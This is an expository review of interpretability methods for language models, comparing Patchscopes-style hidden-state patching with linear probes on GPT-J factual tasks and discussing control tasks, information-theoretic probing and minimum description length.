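Ghandeharioun and colleagues tested how early the token identity prompt can show which token the model will predict next, a question the logit lens and tuned lens were designed to answer. They used four models (LLaMA2 13B, Vicuna 13B, GPT-J 6B and Pythia 12B) and 12,000 passages from the Pile, a large public collection of text. They cut the passages at random lengths to vary the position of the state.

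Their version of the tuned lens needed 10,000 of the passages for training. For each layer, it fits a matrix $A$ and a vector $b$ that bring the state as close as possible to the final one, by minimising

$$\sum_{s} \lVert A h_s^{\ell} + b - h_s^{L} \rVert^2$$

over the training passages $s$. The logit lens and the token identity prompt required no training. The examples of repetition in the prompt used between one and ten randomly chosen tokens.

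The remaining 2,000 passages served as the test set. The main measure, precision@1, is the share of cases in which a method's top token matches the model's final top token. The other measure, surprisal, is $-\log$ of the final probability the model assigns to the method's top token. Lower is better, and a wrong token is penalized less if its final probability is higher. A token with a final probability of 0.5 has a surprisal of 0.69, and one with a probability of 0.01 has a surprisal of 4.6.

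From layer 10 upwards, token identity beat both the logit lens and the tuned lens in all four models, with reported gains of up to 98% in layers 18 to 22. All three methods did worse in the first ten layers, where token identity was about level with the logit lens and slightly behind the tuned lens. Five random sets of repeated tokens gave similar results on LLaMA2, especially in the upper layers. A target prompt with a single token and no examples did worse overall, so the repetition pattern does contribute.

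Patching uses more of the model's computation than the lenses do, though. Both lenses skip the remaining layers, while a state inserted at layer 15 of a 40-layer model passes through 25 more trained layers. Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge this, and conclude that in most cases early states carry the information for the prediction regardless of their context. The result supports the claim that the information can be decoded, but not that it has a simple form, because the later layers may do much of the decoding. Their tuned lens also learns to match the model's final vector, whereas the original learns to match its output probabilities and might have done better.

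### Where the readouts fail

The letter "x" remains in the lower layers, so the model can end up describing the placeholder instead of the name being inspected. Ghandeharioun and colleagues call this *placeholder contamination*. Vicuna 13B described Paris Hilton correctly at layers 5 and 6, but wrote "Placeholder for a variable or concept" at layer 7 and "x is a placeholder" at layer 10. Contamination affected three of the six names for which the researchers print Vicuna 13B's output, while "Queen Victoria" stayed readable through layer 10. None of their six examples from Pythia 12B shows it.

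Contamination can also be hard to recognise. For "Dwayne Johnson" at layer 7, Vicuna generated "Abbreviation for the United States", which the researchers also attribute to the placeholder. A reader who didn't know the right answer might mistake this for a finding about the hidden state.

It also makes the fall in ROUGE-L scores after layer 5 harder to interpret. In that experiment the insertion layer was always the same as the source layer, so with a later source layer, the newly written words could attend to "x" in more layers. The decline may come from the placeholder, as the researchers suggest, or from a change in the states themselves, and the experiment cannot distinguish between the two. They propose trying other placeholders, or patching several tokens or layers at once, but did not test these changes.

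Late source layers can also lower the success rate. For the attribute prompts, the researchers measured it for every combination of source and insertion layer, and it was highest when both were early to middle layers. Their explanation is that late states shift towards predicting the next token. In "The United States won the relay", for example, the late state at "States" would shift towards predicting "won". They suspect that the attribute is still there but harder to access, and that a more elaborate mapping $f$ might recover it. Failing to find information in a late layer is therefore weak evidence that it is gone.

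Patching between different models usually requires a learned mapping. A state from Vicuna 7B has 4,096 numbers and one from Vicuna 13B has 5,120, so one cannot directly replace the other. Even if the lengths matched, the same position in the two vectors could mean different things. Ghandeharioun and colleagues fitted affine mappings (a matrix and a vector, as in the tuned lens) between the layers of the two models. On next-token prediction, precision@1 reached about 0.7 for the best layer pairs in Vicuna and 0.8 in Pythia. Inserting the states at an early layer of the larger model worked best.

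When given states from Vicuna 7B, Vicuna 13B generally wrote descriptions closer to Wikipedia's than the 7B model did. Pythia showed no such benefit, because the 6.9B model already wrote better descriptions than the 12B model. The researchers tested only pairs from the same family, so we don't know whether a similar mapping would work between, say, Pythia and Vicuna.

### What "no training data" leaves to the researcher

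Ghandeharioun and colleagues describe their method as needing no training data, which is true within a single model. The researcher still has to supply a prompt, a pair of layers, an interpreter that can answer the question, a rule for judging free text, and some cases with known answers.

The wording of the prompt can change the results considerably. Gong, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, count Patchscopes and SelfIE among the methods that need little preparation, but warn that a plausible description may not reflect the inserted state. Their own method ranks candidate concepts by how well they match a hidden state. They tested it on 1,518 fact questions, each in three wordings. With Llama 3.1 8B, the right concept was among the top ten in 31% of cases with a direct question and 43% with an instruction to identify the fact from a description. With Gemma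 3 12B, the direct question did better, at 56% against 43% for the instruction. They varied the wording of the source prompt, but results may well be as sensitive to the wording of the target prompt, and the best wording may differ between models.

The interpreter has to be able to answer the question from ordinary text, without patching. If GPT-J cannot complete "The largest city in Burkina Faso", we can't learn anything about a patched state from "Burkina Faso" when GPT-J fails on it. Ghandeharioun and colleagues therefore first ran each attribute prompt with the real name in place of "x" and kept an example only if the right answer appeared within 20 tokens.

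A model's representations may also contain the answer even when its reply doesn't follow the instructions. In the text-game test, Chen and colleagues asked for a choice between two options. LLaMA-2-Chat gave some other answer in 27% of cases at 7B, 18% at 13B and 4% at 70B. Once they excluded those replies, the three sizes had similar accuracy. The smaller models therefore seem to have done worse because they are weaker interpreters.

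The score depends on how the text is judged. For attributes, Ghandeharioun and colleagues count a reading as correct if the expected answer appears anywhere in the first 20 tokens for at least one insertion layer. The 20 tokens allow for a fluent reply that does not begin with the answer, but a simple text search would also accept "The largest city in the country is not New York City". With few-shot prompts, the model may invent more examples after its answer, so the researchers discard the text from the first new example onward.

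If a correct answer from any insertion layer counts as a success, the method gets many attempts. If each of 28 layers had an independent 1% chance of producing the right answer by accident, at least one would do so in $1-0.99^{28}\approx 25\%$ of cases. The true figure would be lower, because neighbouring layers often produce similar text and the attempts are therefore far from independent. Still, a success under this rule means only that some layer works, and a researcher with a new state does not know which one.

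Patching-based inspection needs some labelled cases, though it may need far fewer than a probe does. Researchers need the right answers to filter out questions the model cannot answer and to choose a layer pair and a prompt wording. They should make these choices on examples that they leave out of the reported score, as they should when choosing a probe's layer.

### The cost of trying every layer

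A full sweep of a 28-layer model pairs each source layer with each insertion layer, which makes

$$28 \times 28 = 784$$

generations for a single token of a single source prompt. At 20 tokens each, the model writes 15,680 tokens. One run on the source prompt provides all 28 states, and the model has to process the words before "x" only once, since a change at "x" cannot affect earlier tokens. Most of the cost is in the writing. For the 1,453 examples in the attribute experiment, a full sweep comes to about 1.1 million generations and 22.8 million tokens. Trained two-class probes would need one weighted sum per layer, or 28 for each example.

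Inserting each state at the layer it came from, or at one fixed layer as in SelfIE, reduces the 784 generations to 28. Either option may miss a pair of layers that works better.

The number of patched runs depends on the number of tokens as well as the number of layers. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes a related set-up, in which the researchers save the state at every token of a model's written reasoning. They insert each state into a prompt that requests only the final answer, and check whether the answer changes. To limit the computation, they use only three late layers (27, 29 and 31 in Llama 3.1 8B). With three layers, 300 tokens of reasoning take 900 patched runs, compared with 9,600 for all 32 layers.

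## The two methods compared on the same attributes

Ghandeharioun and colleagues ran the first comparison between a patched prompt and a trained probe in the paper that introduced Patchscopes. They used both methods to look for the same facts in hidden states from the same model. The experiment is from 2024 and uses GPT-J, a small model by current standards, but it is still the main direct evidence on which method recovers more.

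### Twelve kinds of fact

The facts come from a dataset that Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023) compiled for *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*. Each fact has a subject, a relation and an object, such as "United States", "largest city" and "New York City". Ghandeharioun and colleagues started from 25 factual relations and 8 commonsense ones, such as the colour of a fruit.

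For each subject, they took five passages from a collection of Wikipedia text and cut each to at most 20 tokens around the name. One of these source prompts contains the words "included returning Thurman Munson to the team's every". They saved the state at the last token of "Munson" and inserted it into "In their sport, the position played by x". The continuation included "the Yankees' catcher", which counts as correct because it contains "catcher".

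The researchers trained a separate logistic regression probe for each layer on the same kind of state. Its labels were all the distinct answers in the training data. Because many of the tasks were small, they used three-fold cross-validation, splitting the examples into three parts and testing on each part in turn after training on the other two. They dropped relations with fewer than 15 usable examples, which left 12 tasks and 1,453 examples.

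The table gives each method's accuracy in per cent, averaged over all source layers. As a guide to the size of each task, the second column gives the number of pairs that GPT-J completed correctly in a separate test by Hernandez and colleagues, excluding the eight pairs they used as worked examples. Their filter was different, but the column's total of about 1,390 is close to the 1,453 examples in the comparison.

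| Task | Pairs GPT-J knew | Probe | Patchscope | Significantly better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit, inside colour | 10 | 37.4 | 38.0 | Neither |
| Fruit, outside colour | 12 | 35.5 | 71.0 | Patchscope |
| Food's country | 16 | 5.1 | 63.8 | Patchscope |
| Country's currency | 19 | 17.7 | 51.0 | Patchscope |
| Substance's phase | 30 | 73.8 | 91.9 | Patchscope |
| Tool for a task | 31 | 10.1 | 48.1 | Patchscope |
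| Object's category | 53 | 65.6 | 54.8 | Probe |
| Company's CEO | 90 | 5.0 | 47.8 | Patchscope |
| Player's position | 243 | 75.9 | 72.2 | Neither |
| Player's sport | 244 | 53.8 | 46.3 | Neither |
| Star's constellation | 276 | 17.5 | 18.4 | Neither |
| Product's company | 366 | 58.9 | 63.2 | Neither |

The Patchscope was significantly better on six tasks and the probe on one, with no significant difference on the other five. Across the twelve tasks, the Patchscope averaged 55.5% and the probe 38.0%.

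The results look less like a general advantage for patching when the tasks are sorted by number of examples. Ghandeharioun and colleagues report that six of the tasks had fewer than 40 examples, and these are probably the first six rows. The Patchscope outperformed the probe on five of them. Of the six larger tasks, it outperformed the probe only on company CEOs, where almost every company has a different answer.

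### Why the probe scores zero on capital cities

The paper's appendix adds seven tasks on which the probe scored exactly 0% at every layer. The Patchscope scored 67.8% on a country's largest city, 63.0% on the kind of person who does a task, 61.6% on capital cities, 41.7% on a superhero's archenemy, 28.3% on a superhero's real identity, 25.3% on a person's father and 13.6% on where someone works.

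Even a bad classifier would sometimes be right by luck, so a score of zero at every layer suggests that the probe could not have given a right answer. For example, suppose six countries are divided into three parts: France and Japan, Peru and Kenya, and Egypt and Norway. In the first round, the probe trains on the last four countries, so its labels are Lima, Nairobi, Cairo and Oslo. It is then tested on France and Japan. Because Paris and Tokyo are not among its labels, it gets both wrong, even if the two countries can be identified perfectly from the hidden states. The same happens in the other two rounds, so the probe scores zero out of six.

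When some answers recur, the same problem puts a ceiling on the score. If $m$ subjects share an answer, then for any one of them the chance that at least one of the others lands in the training data is roughly

$$1 - \left(\tfrac{1}{3}\right)^{m-1}$$

The chance that the training data includes another subject with the same answer is 0 for a unique answer, 67% for an answer shared by two subjects and 89% for one shared by three. Suppose that, in a set of 20 countries, 4 use the euro and 16 have their own currencies. The probe can only be right about a euro country, and only when another one is in the training data, so its accuracy cannot average more than about 19%. In the real experiment, it scored 17.7% on currencies. The published tables don't include a ceiling for each task, so we can't tell whether that probe read the hidden states badly or about as well as its labels allowed.

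Ghandeharioun and colleagues say the probe failed completely on some tasks for lack of training examples, so they left those tasks out of the main results. That explanation is plausible for capital cities, since the dataset has only 24, but less convincing for fathers. The dataset has 991 people with their fathers, and GPT-J gave the right father for about 206 of them in the test by Hernandez and colleagues. Unless the search for suitable Wikipedia passages removed nearly all of these, the probe had plenty of examples and failed because most fathers appear only once.

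Labeling more subjects would not solve this. If a researcher labels a hundred more countries with their capitals, the probe can return those capitals too, but it still can't return the capital of a country that was left out.

A linear method can avoid the problem if it doesn't use a fixed list of answers. Hernandez and colleagues approximated GPT-J's own route from subject to answer with a single linear map,

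$$\mathrm{LRE}(s) = \beta W s + b$$

where $s$ is the subject's hidden state in a middle layer and the result approximates the final-layer state from which GPT-J predicts the answer. They obtained $W$ and $b$ from just eight examples, by measuring how small changes in $s$ change the final state. The number $\beta$ corrects for the map's tendency to underestimate those changes. The unembedding matrix then scores the whole vocabulary, so the answer can be a city that was not among the eight examples.

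For capital cities, this map gave the same answer as GPT-J in 84% to 87% of cases, depending on the wording of the prompt. This score counts only the first token of the answer and uses a layer chosen to suit the relation, so it can't be compared directly with the Patchscope's 61.6%. But it shows that GPT-J's hidden states contain the capital in a linear form. The probe therefore scored zero because of its label set, and its score is not evidence that linear methods are too weak.

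For company CEOs, however, none of the several linear methods that Hernandez and colleagues tried matched GPT-J's answer more than 6% of the time, although GPT-J could name the CEOs of 69 companies. Like the Patchscope, these methods had no fixed list of answers. The Patchscope's 47.8% is therefore better evidence that the model's nonlinear layers can recover relations that linear methods miss. Hernandez and colleagues found this weakness mostly in relations whose answers are names of people or companies.

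### Early, middle and late layers

The results follow a consistent pattern across source layers that the table's averages don't show. In early layers, the Patchscope did better than the probe on every task, and in middle layers it did better or about as well. Almost all the cases where the probe did better came from late layers. Ghandeharioun and colleagues say in their conference talk slides that the probe may do better when a relation has few possible answers and is easy to separate linearly.

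Patching's advantage at early layers arises partly because an early state still passes through most of GPT-J, which can look up the fact as it normally would. When a name is a single token, such as "Japan", inserting its early state at an early layer is nearly the same as typing the name into the target prompt. The researchers had selected facts that GPT-J could complete when the prompt contained the real name, so patching is almost guaranteed to succeed in these cases.

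The researchers cite an experiment by Hernandez and colleagues to support their view that late states shift towards predicting the next token. In GPT-J, the linear map for an athlete's sport worked well on states from layers 7 to 17, but its performance then dropped steeply. It did not drop this way when the prompts put the sport directly after the name, as in "LeBron James basketball". The sport was then the next token, so late states that predict the next token would still encode it.

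This may also explain why the probe does better in late layers. Patching and the linear map both depend on how GPT-J itself extracts information from a subject's state, and by those layers GPT-J may no longer extract facts about the athlete from that position. A probe is fitted separately at each layer, so it can pick up patterns that remain there even if GPT-J doesn't use them.

Averaging over layers also measures something few researchers would want to know, since someone who wants to read an attribute chooses a good layer and ignores the rest. If the early-layer pattern also holds for object categories, the one task where the probe does significantly better, then the Patchscope leads on that task in early layers and the probe leads by more in later ones. Comparing each method at its best layer, chosen on separate examples, could change the ranking for several tasks.

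### Twenty-eight attempts against one guess

The scoring rules also differed. The researchers scored the probe on one prediction for each state, the label with the highest probability. They scored the Patchscope on 28 texts for each state, one for each layer at which they inserted the state, and counted the result as correct if any of the texts contained the answer.

The any-layer rule can raise the score a lot even without lucky guesses. Suppose that inserting at layer 2 works only for France, at layer 6 only for Japan and at layer 10 only for Peru. Each layer alone is right for one country in three, but the any-layer rule gives a score of 100%.

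Lucky guesses matter most when there are few possible answers and they are common words. A substance is normally a solid, a liquid or a gas. If the interpreter model named one of these at random, three independent attempts would include the right one about 70% of the time. The Patchscope's 91.9% on this task is the highest score in the table, but it is hard to say how much of it reflects the hidden state. Luck is a much less likely explanation when the model correctly names a company's CEO or a country's capital.

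*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of the size of the effect. They reran Patchscopes on Llama 3.1 8B with six of the same tasks. Under the any-layer rule, averaged over source layers 1 to 15, accuracy ranged from 21% to 73%. When they took the state from layer 15 only and inserted it at the first layer only, accuracy ranged from 4% to 22%. The source layers also differ, so it is unclear how much of the drop is due to the scoring rule.

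A researcher can make the scoring more equal in two simple ways. One is to choose a single insertion layer on validation examples and use it for the whole test set. The other is to give the probe several guesses too, by accepting a correct label anywhere in its five most probable. Extra guesses would help the probe on fruit colours but could not help it on capital cities.

The filter on facts that GPT-J could complete also favoured patching, because it removed every case where the interpreter would have failed anyway. By construction, GPT-J scores 100% on the remaining facts when the prompt contains the name, so the Patchscope's 51.0% on currencies means that replacing the name with a single vector preserves about half of that accuracy. The filter also left the probe with fewer training examples. For example, GPT-J could name the CEOs of about 90 of the 298 companies in the dataset.

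### What the significance test measured

Ghandeharioun and colleagues report very small p-values, below 0.00001 for all six of the Patchscope's wins. They calculated each method's accuracy at every source layer, took the difference $d_\ell$ between the two at each layer, and applied a paired t-test:

$$t = \frac{\bar d}{s_d/\sqrt{n}}$$

Here $\bar d$ is the mean of the differences, $s_d$ is their standard deviation, and $n$ is the number of layers. They also applied the Bonferroni correction for twelve tests, which lowers the significance threshold from 0.05 to about 0.004.

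The test treats the layers as independent samples, but neighbouring layers give similar results, and every layer's result comes from the same countries or companies. Entering each layer's result four times would roughly double $t$ without adding any evidence. Treating 28 similar layers as 28 separate experiments exaggerates the certainty in the same way.

A small p-value here suggests that the difference would hold at another layer of GPT-J for the same subjects, but readers are more likely to want to know whether it would hold for other subjects. The sample for that question is the 20 or so countries in the currency task, where each country counts for about 5 percentage points. In their rerun, Li and colleagues used a more suitable test, McNemar's, which compares two methods item by item.

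The paper's reporting also has a few inconsistencies. The appendix describes the test as covering a 40-layer model, but GPT-J has 28 layers. LLaMA2 13B and Vicuna 13B, which the paper uses for other experiments, have 40. The printed t and p values fit about 27 layers, so the calculation was probably done on GPT-J and the description is a mistake. For constellations, the t value is negative although the Patchscope has the higher average. The probe's score on object categories is 65.6% in the main text but 68.9% in the appendix.

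Even so, the largest differences remain. Patching leads by 43 percentage points on company CEOs, or about 38 of 90 companies, and by 59 points on foods. The smaller differences are less certain. The probe leads only on object categories, by 11 points, or about six objects.

### Later comparisons

Few researchers have repeated the comparison, and no later study seems to run an untrained Patchscope and a probe on the same hidden states and score them the same way. Li and colleagues compare patching with a model that sees only the source text, and their results on these tasks include no probe. *Activation Oracles* (2025) reports that researchers had evaluated even the newer, specially trained interpreters only in narrow ways and had done little to compare them with alternative methods on practical tasks.

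The nearest thing to a repeat comes from Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024), in *LatentQA*, who trained a language model to answer questions about hidden states. They compared it with a linear probe and a Patchscope on six of the twelve tasks. A third-party summary of *LatentQA* reproduces these scores, next to which the original GPT-J scores are shown here:

| Task | Probe, GPT-J | Probe, *LatentQA* | Patchscope, GPT-J | Patchscope, *LatentQA* |
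|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country's currency | 17.7 | 17.7 | 51.0 | 24.3 |
| Food's country | 5.1 | 5.1 | 63.8 | 36.2 |
| Player's position | 75.9 | 75.9 | 72.2 | 51.0 |
| Player's sport | 53.8 | 53.8 | 46.3 | 28.9 |
| Product's company | 58.9 | 58.9 | 63.2 | 28.0 |
| Star's constellation | 17.5 | 17.5 | 18.4 | 24.6 |

The summary labels all the *LatentQA* results as coming from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. But the probe's scores match the GPT-J scores to the last digit on all six tasks, which would be very unlikely if they came from a different model. Pan and colleagues most likely took them from the earlier paper. In that case, the two methods were reading different models, and the probe's higher average (38.2% against 32.2%) doesn't show which method reads the same state better.

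Patchscope scores also vary considerably between studies. On a player's sport, the score in the summary is 28.9% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, while Li and colleagues report 73% for the closely related Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, also averaged over 15 source layers. On a food's country, the summary has the higher score, 36.2% compared with 21% in Li and colleagues' rerun. The models are not identical, but differences this large suggest that details of the set-up matter as much as the choice between patching and probing.

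### Few labels, open answers and well-supplied probes

The GPT-J experiment is good evidence for two claims about patching. First, when the possible answers can't be listed in advance, a patched prompt can return an answer that no probe with a fixed label set could give. The seven tasks on which the probe scored zero establish this almost by logic alone, and the Patchscope's scores on them show that the open-ended method often works. Second, when there are only a dozen or two labelled examples, a patched prompt can recover facts that a probe has too little data to learn. The any-layer rule makes the size of this advantage uncertain, but it can hardly explain a gap as large as 5.1% for the probe against 63.8% for the Patchscope.

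The experiment did not test a probe with many labelled examples for each answer. Even the larger tasks had few examples per answer. The 276 stars, for instance, could include as few as three for each of the 88 constellations astronomers recognise, and cross-validation removes a third of them from training. Choo and colleagues, by comparison, had hundreds of training requests for each label. On the two tasks about athletes, which had hundreds of examples and probably far fewer possible answers, GPT-J's probe matched the Patchscope or did slightly better.

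Finding out which method is better when labels are plentiful would require adding examples until the probe stops improving, choosing one pair of layers for the Patchscope on separate data, and testing both methods on the same new subjects. It would also help to test other kinds of property, because all twelve tasks concern facts that GPT-J can output when prompted. Researchers often train probes for properties that a model may be unable to report, or may not report even when it can, such as whether its own answer is honest.

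## What a probe's accuracy shows, and how to check it

A probe that labels 97% of new examples correctly has clearly picked up some pattern, but the score does not show where the pattern came from. The hidden states may encode the property in a form that is easy to read. The probe may instead have learned the task on its own, using each state only to identify its word. Or it may detect a different property that correlates with the label in this dataset. Alain and Bengio compared probes to thermometers, but Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, prefer to compare them to craftspeople, whose results depend on their skill as well as their materials.

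### Random tags for every word

Hewitt and Liang wanted to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. They used part-of-speech tagging, in which the probe labels each word as a noun, a verb and so on, with 45 tags to choose from. The hidden states came from ELMo, a 2018 language model built from recurrent networks, an older design than the transformer. They constructed what they call a *control task* in five steps:

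1. List every distinct word in the texts.
2. Draw one of the 45 tags at random for each word, with tags that are common in real text drawn more often.
3. Give every occurrence of a word its random tag, whatever the sentence. If "love" draws the tag for prepositions, it counts as a preposition in "I love cheese" and in "a love of cheese".
4. Train the same kind of probe on the same hidden states with the new tags.
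5. Measure its accuracy on sentences left out of training.

ELMo never saw these tags, so its states cannot encode them. The probe can get them right only by recognising the word from its state and reproducing the tag that went with it in training. For a word that did not occur in training, the probe has to guess. Hewitt and Liang then define

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

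Their results for ELMo's first contextual layer, in per cent, were:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP with 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large MLP has over a million weights and the linear probe about 46,000. The extra weights add 0.1 points of accuracy on the real tags and 21.6 on the random ones. The MLP may have memorised the real tags too, and its accuracy is no evidence against this. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units barely lowered accuracy on the real task. Dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training and was then the most popular way to constrain MLP probes, did not reliably help. The linear probe also learned 71.2% of the random tags, so using a linear probe does not rule out memorisation.

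Hewitt and Liang also found that the MLP often tagged "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural name, when the correct tag is singular. They suspect that it combined two separate cues, having a plural ending and being part of a name, into a new category. The linear probe made this mistake much less often.

Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. A linear probe scored 97.2% on ELMo's first layer and 96.6% on its second, and several earlier studies had also found a small lead for the first. But the probe scored 71.2% and 65.2% on random tags, so the second layer was more selective (31.4 against 26.0). The first layer may lead because its states make the word itself easier to identify, and the word is a strong clue to its part of speech.

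### Properties of whole sentences

Belinkov points out that control tasks suit properties of words, and that it is less clear how to apply them to sentences. Unlike words, sentences rarely recur. If every sentence gets its own random label, memorising the training labels doesn't help with a new sentence, so accuracy on the control task stays near chance for any probe.

Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021), in *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, had a similar problem with pairs of countries. They trained probes on the vectors of two country names to predict whether the countries share a border, then shuffled the labels and trained again, ten times over. Accuracy on the shuffled labels was between 49% and 52% for every model, so selectivity was roughly accuracy minus chance. The probe reached 85.6% accuracy on BERT, a transformer, with a selectivity of 0.34, and 84.9% on Word2Vec, an older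 set of static word embeddings, with a selectivity of 0.36.

The shuffled labels show that the probes found a real pattern in both cases. But vectors with no context perform just as well, so this does not show that BERT's layers contributed to that pattern. To credit the language model, a researcher also needs a baseline of simpler vectors.

### Control accuracy depends on the states too

In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) used no separate probe, to try to avoid the problem that a probe can learn the task itself. They gave GPT-2 a sentence, a separator, the word to classify and an end marker. They also added one new token to its vocabulary for each tag, and took the new token with the highest probability as the answer. Unlike a Patchscope, this method does not move hidden states between prompts, and it can return only labels from a fixed list.

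Written instructions worked poorly with GPT-2, so they put a *prefix* in front of the text instead, 200 trained vectors that take the place of an instruction. They compared this method with a linear probe and an MLP on the ordinary GPT-2 and on a copy with all its weights reset to random values. A good probe should do badly on the copy, which has learned nothing about language. They also built a control task with a random tag for each word. The accuracies, in per cent, were:

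| Method | Real tags, trained GPT-2 | Random tags, trained GPT-2 | Real tags, reset GPT-2 | Random tags, reset GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt with prefix | 94.3 | 74.5 | 13.1 | 7.7 |
| MLP probe | 94.0 | 69.6 | 47.9 | 45.7 |
| Linear probe | 89.6 | 48.8 | 38.8 | 35.8 |

The two checks give opposite rankings. On the reset model, the prompt scores barely above 12.6%, the accuracy of always choosing the most common tag, so it looks like the best probe. By selectivity on the trained model, it is the worst, with 19.8 points compared with 24.4 for the MLP and 40.8 for the linear probe.

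Li, Cotterell and Sachan conclude that control tasks are at fault. When they reset GPT-2, accuracy on random tags fell for all three methods. If that accuracy measured only what the probe can learn by itself, it should not depend on which model the states come from. The states cannot encode the random tags, but they can make it easier or harder to tell words apart, which a probe has to do before it can memorise anything. The objection seems right, and it fits the difference between ELMo's layers. Selectivity depends on both the probe and the states, so it is safer for comparing two probes on the same states than for comparing two models.

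Their own test also has a weakness. The prefix works through GPT-2's layers, so resetting the weights damages both the states and the layers the prefix needs to read them. The 13.1% therefore shows only that a prefix cannot learn the task through a damaged model. When the model is intact, the prefix can learn many arbitrary pairs of words and tags, as the 74.5% shows. The researchers acknowledge that the prefix may learn part of the task, and that noise in the reset model may be what stops it. Their claim that prompting learns much less on its own is therefore stronger than the evidence supports. The reset model is still a useful baseline for ordinary probes. If an MLP gets 47.9% from an untrained network, it evidently doesn't need any knowledge of language in the states to reach that score.

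### Do hidden states hold any information of their own?

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) raise a more basic objection in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*. Researchers often describe probing as a way to find out how much information hidden states contain about a property. Pimentel and colleagues interpret this literally as the mutual information between the label $T$ and the states $R$, and compare it with the information that the sentence $S$ contains about $T$.

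The model computes the states from the sentence, so by the data processing inequality they cannot hold more information about the label than the sentence does. Now suppose that no two sentences produce exactly the same states. Then the states determine the sentence, at least in principle, and cannot hold less information either. Hence

$$I(T;R) = I(T;S)$$

The assumption is mild, because two long lists of real numbers are almost never identical. By the same reasoning, a network with random weights would hold just as much information about parts of speech as a trained one. We would therefore learn something about English from a perfect probe, but nothing about the model.

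They also draw a practical conclusion. A probe $q$ gives a lower bound on the information:

$$I(T;R) \ge H(T) - H_q(T \mid R)$$

$H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the label before anyone looks at the state, and $H_q(T \mid R)$ is the probe's average loss, both in bits. A smaller loss brings the bound closer to the true value, so researchers should use the most accurate probe they can train, however complex. Pimentel and colleagues call the choice between "the states encode it" and "the probe learned it" a false dichotomy. They add that the ideal solution to a control task is a lookup table, so choosing probes by selectivity favours those that are bad at memorising, even though memorising words is a large part of knowing a language.

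Pimentel and colleagues' own experiment suggests a reply. They trained MLP probes for parts of speech in eleven languages, using either BERT's states or fastText vectors, which are fixed for each word like Word2Vec's. In English, the initial uncertainty about a word's part of speech was 3.61 bits, of which 0.23 remained with the BERT probe and 0.39 with the fastText probe. But in six of the languages, fastText did as well as BERT or slightly better. In theory fastText cannot do better, since BERT's states determine the word and therefore its fastText vector. They explain that a probe cannot easily learn to recover all this information from a limited number of examples.

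In practice, probes measure how easily they can extract information, which is what most people who prefer simple probes wanted to know. A trained network and a random one can hold the same information but differ greatly in how easily a probe can extract it. Pimentel and colleagues accept that measuring ease of extraction is a sensible aim, but object that nobody had defined it properly and that counting a probe's layers is not an adequate definition.

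The two camps differ less in method than in theory. Zhu and Rudzicz (2020) argue in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* that randomising the labels, as in a control task, and randomising the states are equivalent ways to control a probe.

### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, propose a way to measure how easily labels can be extracted from hidden states. In their setup, Alice and Bob both have the hidden states, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. If they share a probe that assigns probability $p$ to the correct label, sending that label takes $-\log_2 p$ bits, which is close to zero when the probe is confident and right. But Bob doesn't have the trained probe, so the total must also include the bits needed to convey it to him.

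In the *online code*, Alice sends the labels in blocks. The first block goes without any model, at $\log_2 K$ bits per label for $K$ possible labels. Both of them then train the same probe on the labels Bob has so far and use it to encode the next block, and so on. The total length is

$$L = t_1 \log_2 K \;-\; \sum_{i=1}^{B-1}\;\sum_{j=t_i+1}^{t_{i+1}} \log_2 p_i(y_j \mid h_j)$$

where $B$ is the number of blocks, $t_i$ the number of labels sent by the end of block $i$, and $p_i$ the probe trained on those labels.

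Suppose Alice sends labels for eight countries, marking each as European or not. The first two labels take 1 bit each. A probe trained on those two gives each of the next two correct labels a probability of 0.8, so they take 0.32 bits each. Trained on all four, it gives each of the remaining four correct labels a probability of 0.95, so they take 0.07 bits each. The total is about 2.9 bits, compared with 8 for sending every label without a model. If the labels were assigned by coin toss, the probes would not help and the total would be about 8 bits or more.

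A property that a probe can learn from a few examples has a short code. One that it learns only after seeing most of the data has a long code, even if its final accuracy is the same. Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's tagging experiment with an MLP with two hidden layers:

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Code length, real tags | Code length, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
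| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 kbit | 302 kbit |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 kbit | 515 kbit |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 kbit | 717 kbit |

Layer 0 holds one fixed vector per word, so a probe can identify "love" but cannot tell whether it is a noun or a verb in a given sentence. The random tags need no context, and accuracy on them at layer 0 was higher than on the real tags for eight of the ten MLP sizes tested. The code for the random tags is nevertheless much longer, because the probe has to learn them word by word. The real tags had the shorter code at all ten sizes.

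Voita and Titov also used a second code, which prunes unnecessary units from the probe during training. At layer 1, the probe for the real tags kept 55 and 35 units in its last two layers, compared with 272 and 260 for the random tags. A probe needs less data and a smaller network for the real tags than for the random ones, which supports the idea that the two codes measure the same thing.

Code length ranks layer 1 above layer 2 for the real tags, while selectivity ranks layer 2 higher, probably because selectivity penalizes a layer for making words easy to identify and code length does not. Code length seems the better measure of how readily a property can be read from a layer, though Belinkov notes that it still depends on the type of probe and the dataset.

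### When true statements are longer than false ones

None of these measures protects against a flaw in the dataset. If another property correlates with the label, a probe can learn that property quickly, with a short code and high selectivity. The following example and its numbers are invented.

A researcher wants a probe that detects whether a statement is true. She copies 500 true statements from an encyclopedia and makes up 500 false ones. The encyclopedia's sentences tend to be longer, so 450 of the true statements have more than ten words and only 50 of the false ones do. On a random split, her linear probe is right 93% of the time. On shuffled labels it gets 50%, so its selectivity is high, at 43 points.

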